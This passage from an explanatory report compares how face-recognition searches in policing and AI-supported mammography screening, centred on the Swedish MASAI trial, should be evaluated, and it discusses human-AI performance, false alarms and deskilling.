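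An arrest is poor proof that a match was right, because the match may have led to the arrest. A police force that counted arrests as successes would have counted the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Robert Dillon. A guilty plea is better evidence, but innocent people sometimes plead guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail or avoid risking a long sentence. Months in custody, like those Jalil Richardson spent, are a strong incentive to accept a deal. Dropped charges do not prove that a match was wrong, since a witness may have withdrawn or the evidence may have been too weak for a trial.

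A more accurate evaluation would sort matches into those that independent evidence confirms, those it contradicts, and those that remain unresolved. If 100 arrests include 60 confirmed matches, five contradicted and 35 unresolved, the error rate is between 5% and 40%. A force that reported only the 5% would be assuming that every unresolved match was correct.

### A randomised trial in breast cancer screening

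Medical researchers have already tested an AI system together with its users on a large scale. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every *mammogram*, a breast X-ray. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce that work without causing radiologists to miss more cancers.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned each woman, after her mammogram, to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

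The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists first read these mammograms without the marks and then with them, which resembles the fourth arm of the proposed study. But they could see the overall risk score from the start, and second readers could see the first reader's assessment, so the trial did not remove anchoring.

When the researchers checked safety after about 80,000 women had joined, the AI-supported group had 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women. A rate of three or lower would have concerned them. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening may have missed these cancers, which tend to be more dangerous than those it finds.

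*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives their totals.

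| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but chance could explain that difference, since the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly.

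The rise in the share of cancers found at screening should be interpreted with caution. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after follow-up ended, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

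The trial also tested one AI system with 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, at a single reading centre. Average results may not hold elsewhere, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025. The review pooled the accuracy of AI working alone, measured as the chance that a mammogram with cancer scores higher than one without. The average was about 89%, but the predicted range for a new setting was 73% to 96%.

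In November 2026, England began a larger trial that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that the trial will run at 30 sites and that at least one radiologist will still read every mammogram.

British police run enough searches to enrol 100,000 in four months. They could randomly assign each search to the usual review or to one in which the reviewer judges first. Learning the outcomes would be much harder, because no registry records who committed each crime, whereas the Swedish researchers could confirm cancers from tissue samples and a cancer registry. A police trial would therefore need hidden tests alongside the real searches.

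### Why AI helps people more with some tasks than others

The Swedish results look much better than those of most experiments that combine people with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy on decisions and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. They also tended to gain when people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

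The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. The Swedish trial compared radiologists working with and without AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people usually did better with AI than without it. The trial had no arm in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether radiologists using AI did better than the AI would have by itself. In the face-matching experiments, people likewise improved when they saw an accurate system's answers, but they still did worse than the system.

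The radiologists' task also differed from reviewing a face search. The Swedish AI assessed each mammogram and directed the second radiologist's time to the highest-risk images. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologist to examine and judge. When a face search returns a false match, the reviewer looks at the same resemblance that caused the software's error.

Sánchez reviewed studies of doctors using AI and found the clearest benefits where the task was to spot something specific. In one randomised trial of colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera), AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found *adenomas*, growths that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the review's only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%.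 That trial used written cases and an old model, so it is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that an accurate system does not automatically make its users accurate.

An average benefit can also hide harm when the system is wrong. Sánchez cites experiments in which wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced the accuracy of people reading medical images, and misled doctors even after they had been trained to use AI. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for the system's right and wrong answers, which the four-arm design allows.

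### Which lessons apply to other alerts

Much of this approach applies to any system whose alerts people act on, including gun detectors and hospital warning systems. Each needs to be tested where people use it, with its own false alarms occurring at a realistic rate. Sánchez cites a model that hospitals had already adopted to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In an independent test, it ranked a patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

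Hidden tests would also suit these systems if they followed the alert through to the person who acts on it. At Kenwood High School, a test that ended with the reviewers' decision would have recorded a success.

Organisations should also keep testing how well people perform without the system. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI routinely. The study compared results before and after the change without a control group, so something else may have caused the fall. If routine AI use did cause it, reviewers may be worse at catching a matching system's errors a few years after it is introduced.

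Tests of face searches also need to measure whether officers look for independent evidence, and whether they stop when they find none, because a closer look at a face cannot settle a false match. In breast screening, a false alarm leads to more tests on the same woman, and a tissue sample can settle the question.

Gallery size is another factor specific to identification. When the police add photographs, a face search can return closer lookalikes, which are harder for reviewers to reject, whereas a mammogram is no harder to read when more women join the screening programme. A force that tests its reviewers with a gallery of one million people therefore needs to test them again before it searches ten million.
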